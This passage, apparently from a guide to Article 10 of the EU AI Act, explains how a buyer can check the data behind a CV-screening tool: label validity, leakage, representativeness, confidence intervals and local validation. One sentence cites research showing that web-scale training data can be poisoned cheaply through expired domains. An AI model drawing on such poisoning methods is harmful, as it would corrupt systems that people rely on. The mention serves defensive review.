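Provenance is where the data came from and why someone collected them. The invented provider can account for this reasonably well, since it can name three employers, the years and the purpose, and can show the contracts under which it received the copies. A description such as "a licensed data set from a trusted partner" doesn't identify the origin, and "publicly available profiles" describes only how easy the data were to get.

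The origin of the labels, meaning the recorded answers, needs to be documented separately from the origin of the data. Suppose one customer's recruitment software marked every remaining applicant "rejected" when a vacancy closed, including people who had applied on the last day and whose CVs no recruiter had read. Even if the provider could trace every CV to its source, the training data could still contain thousands of "rejections" that nobody had decided on.

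The original purpose matters because applicants sent their CVs to get a job, not to help build a product. EU data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for incompatible purposes, and a provider that handled the CVs on its customers' behalf needs its own legal basis before it trains on them. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, expected a company that deploys an AI model, such as the employer, to appropriately assess whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it. The employer should also settle by contract whether the provider may train on data from the employer's own 20,000 applicants a year.

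### Label validity

A label is valid if it measures what the buyer cares about. The employer cares about suitability, but the provider recorded invitations. Suppose a careful panel reread all 10,000 test applications:

| | Recruiters invited | Recruiters did not invite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel finds suitable | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Panel finds unsuitable | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

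The recruiters invited 400 unsuitable applicants and overlooked 400 suitable ones. If 1,350 of the 1,600 invited applicants whom the tool recommended were suitable, and it recommended only 50 of the 400 whom the recruiters overlooked, it would have found 1,400 of the 2,000 suitable applicants, or 70%. The employer would then lose 1,200 suitable applicants a year instead of 800, although every number in the signed test report is correct.

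If a recruiting tool learns from recruiters who overlook certain applicants, it does badly on those applicants too. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

A well-documented case of an invalid label comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues studied software that selects patients for extra care, such as additional nursing and appointments. They compared each patient's risk score from the software with measures of actual health, such as the number of active chronic illnesses. Their records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital between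 2013 and 2015.

The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above a certain threshold. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. If equally sick patients had had the same chance of selection, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those put forward instead of 17.7%.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. Cost was therefore a poor stand-in for illness, and using it favoured white patients. To confirm this, the researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only the label. When the model predicted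 cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When it predicted chronic illnesses, they made up 26.7%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In a letter, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that the software did not discriminate. Optum replied that the cost prediction was only one of several things care teams were supposed to consider.

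An accuracy test would not have caught this error, because the software predicted cost accurately. A buyer could have caught it by asking what the software predicted and whether sick people always cost more. Article 10 requires the provider to address these questions by stating its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

The invented provider could reasonably reply that past decisions are the only labels that exist in large numbers, and that a reader who spends four minutes on each CV needs about 670 hours for 10,000 of them. Job performance after hiring would be a closer measure of suitability, but it exists only for people who were hired, and it depends on managers' opinions. So the provider may have to train on invitations, but it could test the tool against the judgments of a panel that reads the 2,000 invited applications and a random sample of the rest.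 This would take much less time than reading every application and would give a fair estimate of what the tool misses.

Retraining can make the problem worse. If recruiters follow the tool's wrong recommendations, the applicants it rejects are labelled "not invited" in the next training set, and the tool learns from its own mistakes as if they were correct decisions. Article 10 calls for particular attention to bias where a system's outputs influence later inputs, as they do here.

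### Label reliability

Labels are reliable if different people, or the same person on different days, give the same answer to the same case. The provider can measure this by having two recruiters judge the same 500 CVs without seeing each other's answers:

| | Second recruiter: suitable | Second recruiter: unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recruiter: suitable | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| First recruiter: unsuitable | 40 | 360 | 400 |
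| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

They agree on 420 of the 500 CVs, which is 84% and sounds reassuring. But both call most CVs unsuitable, so they would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

1. Each recruiter marks 20% of CVs suitable and 80% unsuitable.
2. If they marked at random in these proportions, they would agree on "suitable" for 4% of CVs (0.2 × 0.2) and on "unsuitable" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8), or 68% altogether.
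3. Real agreement is 84%, which is 16 points above chance. The most they could have gained over chance is 32 points.
4. Kappa is 16 divided by 32, or 0.5.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A widely used scale proposed in 1977 by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch calls 0.5 "moderate", though they admitted that its boundaries were arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the recruiters had each found half the CVs suitable, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. A provider should therefore supply the whole table, not only the coefficient.

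The table is also more informative for the employer than the coefficient. The second recruiter chose only 60 of the 100 applicants whom the first recruiter chose. If experienced recruiters disagree this much, "suitable" probably needs a written definition before anybody measures a tool against it.

High agreement between labelers does not make a label valid, because they may share the same bias. For example, two recruiters who both distrust career breaks may give a qualified candidate the same low rating.

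### Leakage

A reviewer should be suspicious of the 80% because the tool matched the recorded invitations more closely than the two recruiters matched each other. The tool may have averaged out the quirks of many recruiters, or the data may contain a clue that a person reading the CV would not have.

Leakage occurs when the data contain information that the system will not have in use. Suppose recruiters at one customer noted each applicant's earliest starting date only after deciding to invite that person, and the note ended up in the text that the tool read. The tool would learn to associate a starting date with an invitation. It would do well in the test, because the test applications contain the same notes, but worse at the employer, where new applications do not have them yet. If the provider removed the notes and repeated the test, and the tool found only 1,300 of the 2,000 suitable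 applicants, the real figure would be 65%, and the employer would lose 1,400 suitable applicants a year.

The reviewer checks for leakage by asking whether each piece of information exists when the tool makes its recommendation. An employee's referral that arrives with the application is not leakage, however strongly it predicts an invitation. Using it may be unfair to applicants who know nobody at the company, but that is a question of bias rather than leakage.

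A related fault occurs when the same person appears in both the training and the test data, for example because she applied for two vacancies. The test may then measure whether the tool has memorised her CV rather than how well it assesses new ones. Providers can avoid this by keeping all of a person's applications in either the training or the test data, and by testing on applications made after those in the training data.

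A provider can make these mistakes without being dishonest. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiles reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers.

### Datasheets

Much of this information belongs in a datasheet, a document that describes a data set as a manufacturer's sheet describes an electronic component. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern, Vecchione and colleagues, 2021) proposed the idea, with questions about the data's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. Annex IV of the AI Act requires datasheets "where relevant", covering provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning.

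| Subject | Weak entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To power better hiring | To train version 3 to predict invitations to interview |
| Contents | More than 60,000 rich profiles | 60,000 applications for office and shop jobs, 12,000 of them with an invitation |
| Labels | Labelled by experts | Recruiters' decisions at work; two recruiters judged 500 CVs again, with the table of results |
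| Cleaning | Industry-standard methods | Removed 4,100 duplicates and 900 files that the software could not read, most of them in two columns |
| Known gaps | None | No information on how rejected applicants would have performed |

The entry on cleaning is the most valuable one here. The 900 files the provider discarded were the kind of CV that the tool misreads, so a test on the cleaned data would be unlikely to detect the fault. The provider probably saw this as tidying up. A reviewer should always ask how many records each step removed and what those records had in common.

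Providers write their own datasheets and can leave out unfavorable information. A datasheet with specific, slightly unflattering numbers deserves more trust than a polished one without them, but the employer should still look at some records.

### A reviewer's questions, and 200 records by hand

The order of the questions matters, because a bad answer to an early one makes the later ones nearly pointless.

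1. What does the recorded answer stand for, and is that what the employer wants to know?
2. Who gave the answers, under what instructions, and how often did they agree?
3. Did every piece of information in the data exist before the answer did?
4. Do any people appear in both the training and the test data?
5. Where did the records come from, and what had the people in them been told?
6. Which records did the provider remove or change, and why?
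7. Which biases and gaps did it look for, and what did it do about those it found?

Lawyers should begin with the fifth question if there is any sign that the provider obtained the data unlawfully. Otherwise, a reviewer with one afternoon should spend most of it on the first three questions.

The employer can check the labels by reading a sample of the test data. It should choose the records itself, at random, from the full list of record numbers. From the 10,000 test applications, it might draw 100 that the provider labelled suitable and 100 that it labelled unsuitable, because a plain random sample of 200 would contain only about 40 labelled suitable. Two people who know the jobs then judge each CV separately, without seeing the label or the tool's recommendation, and settle their disagreements afterwards. At four minutes a CV, the judging takes each of them just under two working days.

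With the labels in the panel's table above, the readers should reject about 20 of the 100 "suitable" applicants and accept about 5 of the 100 "unsuitable" ones. An error rate of 5% among the 8,000 applicants labelled unsuitable would mean that the test counted about 400 suitable people as unsuitable. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 180 to 900. Even 180 would be a reason to ask for a new test with better labels. If the readers found no errors in 100 records, the true error rate could still be around 3%.

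The readers should also see each original file next to the text that the tool received from it. They can then spot within seconds that a work history lost half its lines in conversion, which would not show up in any summary statistic. Because the CVs are personal data, the provider will probably want to remove names and hold the session on its own premises, and neither measure weakens the check much.

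### Sensitive data and Article 4a

The health-care researchers could find the bias only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. Most European companies do not have such records, and the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits using them. It gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation, among others, but not to data on sex or age. Comparing results for men and women, or for people over and under fifty, therefore needs an ordinary legal basis but no special exception, even if a provider cites data protection as its reason for not doing so.

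For the protected categories, the European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act in July 2026, replacing a narrower rule in Article 10. Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use such data to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The new article extends the permission to deployers, so the employer could test the CV tool itself, and to companies that make or use other AI systems and models. For this second group, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. According to the recitals, the permission runs from the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, so that providers can prepare for the high-risk rules. The company must meet all of these conditions:

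- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse by technical means and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
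- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

These safeguards limit what a buyer can check. The employer cannot ask to see the sensitive records, and after deletion nobody can rerun the test. It should ask for the counts behind each comparison and the written explanation that the last condition requires. The ban on transfer also seems to prevent the employer from sending its applicants' ethnic data to the provider for analysis, although a provider acting only on the employer's instructions might argue that it is not another party.

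The article permits such tests but does not oblige deployers to run them or applicants to answer questions about their origin. Applicants who decline to answer may differ from those who do.

The privacy objection is that a rule against discrimination should not lead every software company to collect the information that makes discrimination easiest. The data can leak, and companies can use bias checks as an excuse to keep them. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, commented on the proposal in January 2026. They supported its general aim but, according to Mondaq's summary, wanted lawmakers to limit such processing to cases where it is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is sufficiently serious.

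Lawmakers accepted part of this. According to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), the proposal had required only that the processing be necessary and proportionate for deployers and for other AI systems. The adopted text requires strict necessity for everyone. The data protection authorities also acknowledge that undetected bias carries risks, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Leaving a person's origin unrecorded does little to help her if a tool rejects her because of it.

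This reply is convincing for hiring tools, where discrimination can deprive people of their livelihood. It is weaker for trivial software, and it depends on small companies handling sensitive data as carefully as the conditions require. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the Commission and the board are preparing joint guidelines that will cover bias detection. Until the final guidelines are published, the employer would be wise to check for bias by sex and age first, and then use tests that need no sensitive data.

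### Synthetic CVs

Synthetic data are records generated by a computer rather than collected from real cases. Article 10 does not exempt them, so all the earlier questions apply, and the generator counts as part of their origin.

Suppose a provider uses a language model to write 5,000 CVs of "suitable" shop assistants and 5,000 of "unsuitable" ones, and its CV tool sorts 96% of them correctly. The labels are perfectly reliable because the provider fixed them in advance, but their validity is poor because the test measures how well the tool's sorting matches the language model's portrayal of a good shop assistant. If the tool runs on the same language model, the test is close to circular.

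Small, controlled changes to real CVs work much better. The provider can take 500 CVs in one column, produce the same 500 in two columns and count how many recommendations change. The layout should make no difference, so nobody needs to know which candidates are suitable. The same method works for names. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent American employers fictitious CVs that differed only in the name, and those with typically white names received about 50% more replies. A provider can run this experiment on its own tool in an hour without ethnic data, which is one reason why Article 4a treats sensitive data as a last resort. But swapping names detects only a reaction to the name, and will not reveal whether the tool marks down foreign degrees or certain postcodes.

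Synthetic training data carry a risk that builds up gradually. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained over several generations on the output of earlier models lose rare cases first. In recruitment, those would be applicants with unusual careers.

### Training data that nobody can list

If the CV tool runs on a general-purpose language model, that model was trained mostly on text from the web, more than anyone could read. The model's developer has to publish a summary of the training content. Under the Commission's 2025 template, this summary should list the largest tenth of the internet domains from which the developer collected text. The list gives the reviewer a rough idea of the mixture but no records to check.

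Researchers who have access to a training dataset can examine what it contains. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap, Marasović and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a filtered copy of part of the web used to train language models. They found many patents, machine-translated text, and questions from tests used to evaluate models. They also found that a filter that removed pages containing blocklisted words had removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

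Even a complete list of web addresses would not establish what the training data contained, because pages change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) shows that an attacker could have taken over 0.01% of either of two large image collections for $60 by buying expired internet domains.

A reviewer cannot confirm that data like these meet Article 10, and should write "unknown" in that row. The provider did choose the CVs it used to adapt the model, any examples in its instructions to the model and, most importantly, the test set. It can answer all seven questions about those data, and not knowing about the other data does not excuse it from doing so.

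Training data from the web can also leak test outcomes. A language model's training data may include the career page of someone who applied in 2019 and got the job. If the test CVs include names, the model may recommend her partly because of that page, but the outcomes of next year's applications won't be in its training data. The provider should remove names and former employers' staff pages from the test or, better, use applications more recent than the model's training data.

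## Whether the data represent the people the system will judge

A data set is representative to the extent that it matches, in the respects that matter, the people the system will judge and the conditions it will be used in. Accurate labels help little if the data describe the wrong people. The provider could test its CV tool on flawless records of Danish engineers and learn almost nothing about how it treats applicants to a German shop. The same 2,000 applications can represent one employer's applicants well and another's badly, so a provider that calls its data "representative" still has to name the population and the respects in which the data match it.

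Researchers often leave this out too. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) examined 108 papers that introduced data sets at a large machine-learning conference in 2021. Ten claimed their data were representative without justifying the claim, and the papers as a whole used several notions of representativeness that can conflict.

### Miniature, coverage and enough cases

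A data set is a miniature of a population if every group has the same share in both. It has coverage if every relevant group appears, whatever its share. Measuring how well a system works for a group also requires a large enough number of cases from that group, regardless of its share.

Assume that 5% of the employer's applicants are over 55 and that one applicant in five is suitable at any age. Three possible test sets then compare as follows:

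| Test set | Applicants over 55 | Miniature? | Coverage of older applicants? | Enough older cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 2,000 of the employer's applications | About 100, of whom 20 suitable | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1,000 applicants over 55 and 1,000 younger ones | 1,000, of whom 200 suitable | No | Yes | Nearly |
| 20,000 applicants to a graduate scheme | None | No | No | No |

The random sample gives a sound overall figure but a very rough one for older applicants. The half-and-half set gives a more precise figure for older applicants but a misleading overall one. If the tool finds 65% of suitable older applicants and 81% of younger ones, the half-and-half set gives an overall rate of 73%, while the employer would see 80%. Although the graduate set is ten times larger than the others, it is useless for judging older applicants.

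One of Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's measures of coverage is entropy, $-\sum s_i \ln s_i$, where $s_i$ is the share of group $i$. It is 0.20 when 5% of applicants are over 55 and reaches its maximum, 0.69, when the two age groups are equal. Raising the coverage score therefore makes the data a worse miniature of this employer's applicants.

### What "sufficiently representative" means

Article 10(3) requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups on whom deployers will use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, a combination of data sets may meet these criteria even if one of them alone does not. A provider can reasonably rely on this rule by adding an extra sample of older applicants to a random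 one. But a reviewer should reject the argument that plenty of older applicants in the training data make up for a test with only 20 suitable ones, because the examples a tool learned from are no evidence of how well it judges new people.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) attributes the word to the European Parliament's wish to narrow the duty, and criticises the resulting legal uncertainty. Similarly, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) found no adopted standard, guideline or case law that settles what level of accuracy is "appropriate". It treats the choice of test population as a value judgement as well as a technical one.

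A workable reading is that the data are sufficient if they can support the provider's claims about the tool's intended purpose. A provider that sells a hiring tool for "all vacancies" needs data on every kind of applicant, but it can leave out shop applicants if it sells the tool only for office jobs. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the relevant groups, so the test data must also include enough people from each group to keep the margin of error tolerable. No authority has confirmed this reading.

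Article 10(4) also requires the data to take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use. For the CV tool, relevant features of that setting could include German vocational certificates and the fact that many applicants now write their CVs with a chatbot. The duty covers the setting the provider intends, such as retail employers in German-speaking countries, not each customer's own, so a provider can comply even if its data fit this particular employer badly.

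Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, authorities presume that a system meets Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the intended setting. The provider first has to show that the data do reflect that setting, and the presumption does not cover Article 10(3).

### Comparing the test set with the employer's applicants

Suppose the provider has replaced its old test with a better one. A panel judged 2,000 applications and found 400 applicants suitable, and version 5 of the tool recommended 320 of them, again 80%. The employer can compare the applications in this test with its own records. Its recruitment software has most of the figures, and it can estimate the share of CVs with two columns to within about three percentage points by checking 500 at random.

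| Characteristic | Employer's applicants | Provider's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Want a shop job | 70% | 25% |
| Over 55 | 5% | 5% |
| Under 30 | 40% | 20% |
| CV in two columns | 15% | 2% |
| Suitable | 20% | 20% |

The difference in shop jobs matters only if the tool treats shop and office applicants differently. Suppose it found 255 of the 300 suitable office applicants (85%) and 65 of the 100 suitable shop applicants (65%). The employer can then reweight the results to its own mixture:

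$$\text{expected rate} = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of the employer's suitable applicants who belong to group $g$, and $r_g$ is the rate at which the tool found suitable applicants from that group in the test. The result is 0.30 × 85% + 0.70 × 65% = 71%. The employer should expect to lose about 1,160 suitable applicants a year instead of 800, even though the provider described the tool and the test accurately. Because the shop figure comes from only 100 people, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 78%.

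Reweighting fails for the two-column CVs. The test contains 40 of them, with perhaps eight suitable applicants, and eight people are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The employer receives 3,000 such CVs a year.

The matching 5% for older applicants may also hide a difference in the jobs they want. All 100 older applicants in the test may have wanted office work, while most of the employer's older applicants want to work in a shop. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that data can match a population on every variable separately and still differ in the combinations. A reviewer should at least check combinations of the two or three variables most likely to matter, here age and type of job.

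The last row of the table shows that if the provider had tested the tool on equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable applicants, 88% of the shortlist would have been suitable, compared with 64% at the employer. The tool would have made each kind of mistake at the same rate, but far fewer of the applicants would have been unsuitable.

Many providers will report only the total, that the tool found 320 of the 400 suitable applicants. The 80 it missed could include all 20 of the suitable applicants over 55 or none of them, so the tool's success rate for older people could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The 80 could also all be among the 100 suitable shop applicants, so the employer can be sure only that the tool found at least 20 of those.

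The employer should ask for the number of applicants, suitable applicants, and suitable applicants found by the tool in each group. These counts are not personal data unless a group is tiny, in which case the provider can report "fewer than five". A provider that never recorded age can usually estimate it from the dates of schooling on CVs, and data protection law requires no special exception for processing age or sex. If the provider still refuses to give the counts, the employer should treat the group as untested.

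### Thirteen out of twenty

Suppose the provider sends the counts. Of the 100 applicants over 55 in the test, 20 were suitable, and the tool found 13 of them. That is 65%, compared with 80% overall.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result. For small groups a good choice is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

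Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate (0.65), $n$ is the number of suitable older applicants (20), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

1. The middle part of the numerator is 0.65 + 0.096 = 0.746.
2. The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(0.0114 + 0.0024) = 0.230.
3. The denominator is 1 + 3.84/20 = 1.192.
4. The limits are (0.746 − 0.230)/1.192 = 0.43 and (0.746 + 0.230)/1.192 = 0.82.

The tool's true rate for older applicants could therefore be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. It may treat them as well as everyone else, or it may miss more than half of the suitable ones. Each year, it would miss between 36 and 113 of the employer's 200 suitable older applicants. A provider that reports "no statistically significant difference by age" is telling the truth, but a test this small would have given the same result even if the difference were serious.

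Reports often use the simpler Wald interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which is unreliable in small groups. If the tool had found all 20 older applicants, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, showing no uncertainty, while Wilson's would run from 84% to 100%. In simulations for clinical models, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that Wald intervals contained the true value less often than they should.

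The employer can also calculate how many people a useful test needs. To measure a rate of about $p$ to within $d$ either way:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.80 \times 0.20}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

Measuring a rate of 80% to within five points takes about 246 suitable older applicants. Since one in five is suitable, the provider would need about 1,230 older applicants. A random sample would need 24,600 applications to include that many, more than the employer receives in a year, so the provider has to seek out older applicants.

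Detecting a difference between two groups takes more people than measuring one group. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for checking clinical risk models, gives a formula for the smallest gap that a test can detect reliably:

$$\text{gap} = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The two $z$ values add up to 2.8 for the usual choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The formula treats both groups as if they were the size of the smaller one. With 20 suitable older applicants, the result is 35 points, or about 26 if the calculation uses the 380 suitable younger applicants in the test. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,000 suitable applicants in each group, which means testing about 5,000 older applicants.

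Few providers could manage that, and demanding it would be unreasonable. By the same formula, about 110 suitable people per group, or some 560 older applicants, are enough to detect a gap of 15 points. The employer should decide how large a gap it would refuse to accept and ask whether the test could have detected it. Hospitals face the same difficulty, even with much larger records. In the benchmark behind *KAISEN*, the typical group had 308 patients, but in the simulations, detecting a five-point gap required roughly 8,000 per group.

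### Overlapping groups

The numbers shrink quickly when characteristics combine. If half of the 100 older applicants are women, and one in ten of those women has a foreign degree, the test contains five such people and probably one who is suitable. With one suitable applicant, the tool's success rate for this group can only be 0% or 100%. Yet these applicants may be most at risk, because the tool's faults can combine.

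Small groups also make verdicts unstable. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes 20 random divisions of COMPAS, a much-studied set of American criminal records. For one small overlapping group, a simple pass mark indicated unfairness in about half of the divisions. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes audits in which researchers reran the same models under different numerical settings. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark, six changed, while none of the other 43 did. One comparison relied on 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, which came from only 38 and 24 patients. Hiring data have the same problem, because someone who applies for eight vacancies may be counted as eight people.

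Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If a provider compares 40 groups with the rest at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look different by chance even if the tool treats everyone alike. The provider can then dismiss a real problem as one of these false alarms.

The acceptance rule can give the provider a reason to collect more data. If the tool passes unless a difference is statistically significant, a small test suits the provider because almost no difference will be significant. The employer could instead require the lower end of every group's interval to be at least 70%. The older applicants' 43% fails that rule, while a rate of 80% among 246 people passes, with a lower end of about 75%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) similarly supports designing fairness measures around statistical tests, because well-chosen tests reward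 developers for gathering more data. Even this rule is impractical for tiny groups, and the honest entry in the file is "not measured", with a safeguard such as having a person read those applications in full.

### Why accuracy changes in a new place

External validation means testing a system on people from outside the places where it was developed. Local validation means testing it at the buyer's own site. Either can give results that differ from the developer's, even if the developer reported everything correctly. The new site may have a different mixture of people, as with the shop jobs, or a different share of positive cases. Inputs can also have a different meaning there. At a firm that calls every shop assistant a "manager", for example, the title doesn't indicate experience. The new site may also define success differently.

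The best-known example is a model sold by Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation in 2021.

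The researchers studied 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases.

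The new hospital only partly explains the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, pointed to Epic's labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Since both the patients and the definition changed, we can't tell from the fall how much accuracy a model would lose from an ordinary change of site.

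Later studies separate these effects a little better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version and obtained 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one network, the figure ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's claims held up better for its patient deterioration index, which scored 0.79 in outside studies, almost the same as the 0.80 pooled from the company's own sites.

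Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's 0.83 to 0.86, so the 2021 result no longer describes the current product. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could have missed far more patients than it expected, and an employer that copies another customer's cut-off for the CV tool runs the same risk.

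All four systems had adjusted the model locally before the study. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it without adjustment on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. They obtained 0.86 when they counted one score per stay, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, as clinicians see them.

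They also broke the results down by age. At the recommended alert score, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but only 35% among those under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 49%. That interval is wide, but all of it is below 67%, so even a small group can be enough to show a difference this large.

### A trial on the employer's own past applications

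The employer can run a local validation before it signs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, provide a good pattern. Their hospitals ran Epic's second version silently for almost six months, storing its scores where no clinician could see them, and then compared the scores with what happened to the patients. An employer can do the same with last year's applications, provided that it arranges the following:

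- a random sample of all applications, including those that recruiters rejected at once;
- the exact version and cut-off on offer, with written confirmation that the provider never trained on these applications;
- fresh judgements by people who know the jobs and see neither the tool's recommendation nor the old decision;
- a minimum acceptable result, which the employer writes down before anyone sees the scores;
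- a legal basis for reusing the CVs, and a contract for processing them.

A sample of 1,230 applications should contain about 246 suitable applicants, enough to measure the overall rate to within five points. Reading the sample would take one person 82 hours at four minutes per application. If the employer also reads all of last year's applications from people over 55, about 1,000, it can measure the tool's rate for them to within about 5.5 points. It then has to weight the older applicants back down to 5% before it calculates the overall rate.

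If the provider proposes a different cut-off after the trial, as it often rightly will, the employer needs new applications to check it.

Comparing the tool's recommendations with last year's invitations does not replace reading the documentation, though many employers will want to skip the reading. The comparison takes little effort and reveals gross failures, such as a tool that cannot read the employer's application form. But past invitations are the same kind of imperfect label that the provider trained on. Recommending a good applicant whom a recruiter overlooked counts as an error, and overlooking her as the recruiter did counts as a success.

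Rereading only the applications on which the tool and the recruiters disagreed corrects the first mistake but not the second, because nobody looks again at the people whom both rejected. The employer should also reread a random sample of those applications. Even a full panel's result depends on how the panel defines suitability. In Dutta and colleagues' trial, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used, and "suitable for the job" is defined much more loosely than sepsis.

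### Equal representation or equal performance

Some people want data sets to represent groups equally, or at least to boost small ones. Their best argument is that a model with few examples of a group may learn little about it, and a provider can count the examples long before it has a working product. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard observe that covering all groups also appeals to a sense of inclusion. Article 10's duties on bias also concern the data that go into a system, while most fairness measures concern its outputs, as *It's complicated* (2025) points out.

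Others hold that only performance counts, because wrong rejections harm applicants whatever their group's share of the data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) give this view some support in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. Using seven data sets, including credit, income and medical images, they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data but kept it in the test data. In other runs they changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, or varied how strongly the remaining data revealed group membership. Underrepresentation caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Biased labels caused more, especially where the model could infer group membership from other information. None of the data sets concerned recruitment, so the finding may not carry over fully, but it fits the case of the CV tool. Adding 5,000 older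 applicants to the training data will not help older applicants if recruiters wrongly rejected many of those 5,000.

Equal performance has weaknesses too. A provider can measure it only with trustworthy labels and large groups, and can achieve it by making the tool worse for the groups it serves better. A tool that found 65% of suitable applicants at every age would perform equally, but the employer would miss 1,400 of them a year instead of 800, with no benefit to anyone over 55.

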